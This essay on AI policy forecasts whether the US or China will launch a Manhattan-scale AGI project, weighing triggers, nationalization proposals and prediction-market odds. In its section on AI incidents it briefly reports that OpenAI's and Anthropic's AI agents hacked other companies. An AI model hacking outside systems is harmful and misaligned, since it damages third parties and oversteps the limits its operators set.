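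## What would trigger a Manhattan-scale effort, and how likely is it?

Neither the United States nor China was known to be running a Manhattan-scale AGI project in December 2026, and the US government probably won't start one before 2029. In 2026 it responded to powerful AI mostly with voluntary agreements and temporary restrictions. A war over Taiwan or a collapse of private funding could still put the leading labs under government control, but neither would clearly bring AGI sooner. There is no good forecast of how likely such a project is, because the public forecasting questions are stale, loosely worded or answered by too few forecasters.

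### A test for a Manhattan-scale project

A program is comparable to the Manhattan Project if the state aims to build AGI, directs the leading developers, and either spends about 0.4 percent of GDP a year or controls as many AI chips as that money would buy. In the United States, that share of GDP is $122 billion, enough for about 880,000 Rubin chips at the price used earlier. In China, it is about 560 billion yuan, or $80 billion.

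| Condition | United States, December 2026 | China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim to build AGI | No federal program has this goal | No known program |
| Money or chips | $29.5 billion requested for military AI computing | About $59 billion a year planned for data centers |
| Direction of leading developers | Voluntary commitments | Labs still compete |

China comes closer in spending, since its planned data-center network would cost about 0.3 percent of GDP a year. But the network would serve the whole economy rather than a single AGI project.

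### What Washington did in autumn 2026

On September 29, six AI and chip companies signed a nonbinding "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Vice President Vance said that day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

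President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President Vance, Defense Secretary Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Bessent. The Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), and the White House has disclosed no budget for it. *Who is Jay Clayton?* (Financial Express) reports that it will not work as a research laboratory.

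The Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027. The Force may also consider whether labs should have to report security breaches to the government, but none of its reported tasks involves building AGI.

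Officials talk about winning the AI race, but they expect companies to do the work. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". In May, Trump canceled the signing of an order on reviewing new models because he thought it might endanger the American lead. The version he later signed made the reviews voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). A president with these views has good reason to help the labs build faster rather than take them over.

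The Democratic victories in both chambers make a large appropriation harder to pass. From January 2027 it would need Democratic votes, and some Democrats want to slow AI development. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

But divided government does not rule out a crash program. Congress was divided in March 2020 and still passed Covid relief quickly. A president could also use foreign investment pledges, as Trump plans to do for the Ohio power plants, though the investors would expect a return.

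### A sudden Chinese lead

A Chinese lead is the trigger most likely to make the US government speed up. A Chinese model clearly ahead of every American one could increase government funding for AI, as Soviet spaceflight did for Apollo. A smaller shock came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, but the government left the response to companies and did not start a project.

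The quickest response to a real Chinese lead would be to give the best American lab more chips and power. Washington would probably also tighten export controls. A full national project would make more sense if no single lab had enough chips to catch up. But a Chinese lead would probably come from a better algorithm, which American researchers could copy or rediscover without a new agency. Lawfare has published a proposal for a broader, Apollo-style AGI program, with the caveat that the idea may seem unrealistic while the administration is shrinking the government.

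The equivalent shock for Beijing would be an American model that Chinese labs could not match or copy. Beijing might then merge its labs, but it would still be short of chips.

### An AI with clear military value

In Aschenbrenner's account of the atomic bomb in *Situational Awareness*, experiments convinced most of the scientists and then the government. He expects AI progress to convince officials in the same way, which could trigger a similar effort.

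In 2026 the government began to treat frontier models as dangerous, but it restricted them instead of building its own. It lifted the June export controls on two Anthropic models after working with the company to strengthen the models' security, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February was about the terms for using an existing model.

Traders did not treat the Pentagon's actions as the start of a takeover. When it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, they cut their estimate of the company's value at its stock-market debut from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then restored it within days, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. This was partly because they expected Anthropic to win on appeal, but it did not.

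If a model had an obvious military use, the government would therefore probably adopt it quickly and limit who else could have it. The Pentagon has less reason to start its own project than the Army had in 1942, because it can buy a frontier model, while the Army had to build the atomic bomb itself.

### War over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would give the government its strongest legal and political case for directing the labs, but it would also cut off most of the new chips. TSMC's Arizona plants could replace only a small part of its output in Taiwan. Memory shipments from South Korea could also be at risk.

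Suppose the war stops 90 percent of new AI chips. In a normal year the American stock grows 3.3-fold, which means that companies add 2.3 times what they already have. With a tenth of those additions, the stock grows only 1.23-fold. After one year, the loss is

ln(3.3 / 1.23) / ln 3.3 = 0.83 years

or ten months. If the interruption lasts two years, the loss is about 17 months.

Pooling the five leading labs' chips would be equivalent to about 13 months of fleet growth, so it could make up for one year of war but not two. The industry as a whole would still fall behind. A budget of $122 billion would help little, because there would be few new chips to buy. The cost of the war alone would not prevent a project, since the Manhattan Project was only a small part of wartime spending.

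The war would also narrow the American lead. In September 2026 the United States had about 14 times the AI computing power that China officially reported. If the American stock grew 1.23-fold in a year of war and China's kept growing 2.5-fold, the ratio would fall to about seven. China would probably lose access to imported chips and equipment too, so its stock might not grow that fast.

The state would try to speed up AI in such a war, but progress would probably be slower than in peacetime.

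### A grave AI incident

A serious accident or attack would more likely lead to restrictions than to a Manhattan-scale effort. By autumn 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked other companies, and the White House responded with the voluntary promises of September 29. If an AI system killed many people, Congress would probably go much further, perhaps with licensing or a pause.

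A ban on private work could still lead to a government project. Legislators who feared both AI and China might stop the companies and let one secure laboratory continue. That laboratory could receive many more chips than any company has now, so its work could speed up even while the country's total effort shrank. AGI would probably arrive later than under private competition, unless concentrating the chips made up for the researchers and experiments lost elsewhere.

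The source of the harm would affect the response. If a Chinese model caused it, officials could easily conclude that America needed to move faster.

### A collapse of private funding

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Schneier and Sanders argue that both companies started out promising to serve humanity but gave in to the market pressures they had criticized.

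A government could reach Manhattan-scale spending almost by accident if it rescued AI companies. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, and it cannot cancel about 80 percent of that, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A government that took over the company and kept its commitments would owe about $52 billion a year, more than 40 percent of a Manhattan-sized budget. Two or three such rescues would meet the spending condition.

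Such a rescue would bring AGI sooner than letting the labs close, but it would probably not restore the pace of 2026. Voters would ask why they were paying for a technology that investors had rejected. The Trump administration has ruled out a bailout, and a larger company could buy a failing lab instead. Of the five triggers, this is the most likely to make a state the owner of a lab, but a state seems unlikely to start a race at that point.

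### Who wants public ownership?

Proposals for public ownership come from several political directions, and few of them aim to speed up AI development. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), national security journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. Italy's Five Star Movement has called for "state-run artificial intelligence" to protect public institutions from large technology companies, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026).

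Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, suspects the labs of wanting more government involvement for selfish reasons. He told CNBC that many of his clients would end up suing the labs unless nationalization happened first. He favors a partnership between the state and software companies.

In June, Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take equity stakes, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting such deals.

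In the autumn Trump again said "I might" when *TIME* asked about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 percent, which would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking. But the government's stake of almost 10 percent in Intel came without a board seat, and a similar stake in OpenAI would not let officials decide what the company trains.

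### What forecasters expect

The most relevant public forecasts come from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Manifold, where people bet play money.

| Question | Source and date | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched? | Metaculus, October 2026 | Median of February 19, 2028 | 91 |
| Will the group that develops the first AGI be "part of a government project"? | Metaculus, October 2026 | 11% | 97 |
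| US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project" | Manifold, April 2026 | 8% by 2026, 42% by 2027, 77% by 2030 | 7 |
| "Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029? | Manifold, December 2024 | 40% | 38 |
| America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029 | Manifold, September 2025 | 23% | 9 |
| Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030? | Manifold, June 2026 | 65% | 39 |

The last figure comes from CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?*, which republishes Manifold's odds. Those odds were 42 percent in January 2025.

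Much of the Metaculus forecast is probably out of date, although it looks like the best one available. The question opened in 2020 and gained only two forecasters between October 2025 and October 2026. Its forecasters still gave a 25% chance to a launch before July 10, 2026, after that date had passed without a known project. Either they think a secret project exists or, more likely, many of them have not updated their answers.

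Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system is November 2030, almost three years after its median date for a government project. Yet forecasters give a government project only an 11 percent chance of building AGI first. These forecasts come from different groups, but together they suggest that a project could start and still have little to do with who reaches AGI.

Loose wording is a bigger problem on Manifold. The question about a public AI "Manhattan Project" counts any single government investment of $10 billion or more in AI, even if it isn't an attempt to build AGI. If Congress approved the Pentagon's $29.5 billion computing request, the question could resolve as yes. China's $295 billion data-center plan might already qualify. The U.S. government's $8.9 billion stake in Intel was about a tenth below the threshold, though Intel mostly makes chips.

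The new federal vocabulary makes it easier to mistake a government program for a national superintelligence project. The White House's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* announces a "race for Super Intelligence" and lists the Genesis Mission under that heading. The Justice Department also has a Super Intelligence Task Force, but its job is to coordinate law enforcement, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A careless judge could make this mistake with the renamed Pentagon office, which has a large computing budget.

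Nationalization questions have the same weakness. In September 2025, Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* gave a 78 percent chance of "soft nationalization" of some frontier company by 2030 and a 47 percent chance of "hard nationalization." For OpenAI, the chance of hard nationalization was 21 percent.

The strict question on Manifold has the opposite problem because it requires the government to move at least 200 researchers to a secure location and spend $1 trillion on computing before 2029, in a project mainly for national security. That sum is about eight years of Manhattan-sized budgets, so the 40 percent forecast from 2024 now looks far too high. The question is based on Aschenbrenner's prediction, which he gave without a probability, that a project will be under way "by late 26/27/28". Washington has become more worried about AI, as he expected, but the project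 has not appeared.

The most careful estimate comes from an expert workshop described in IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. Participants gave a 34 percent chance that a US government-led project would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold (AIR-10), assuming that it appears in the United States by 2035. Forecasters averaged 28 percent and subject experts 40 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent. Participants thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium, at 14 percent, followed by a single private contractor at 9 percent and a nationalized company at 4 percent. The workshop did not require Manhattan-scale spending, so its estimate should be higher than the chance of a project that meets all three conditions.

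Scenarios describe how a takeover might happen but not how likely it is. In one of the two endings of "AI 2027", the president uses the Defense Production Act in late 2027 to move rival labs' chips to the leading developer.

Any estimate of the chance of a Manhattan-scale AGI effort in the United States by the end of 2028 is rough and depends on guesses. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the five shocks occurs, a one-in-three chance that Washington then takes charge of the leading labs, and a 50 percent chance that the resulting effort aims at AGI and reaches Manhattan scale. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 7 percent. Doubling the first two guesses raises it to about 27 percent.
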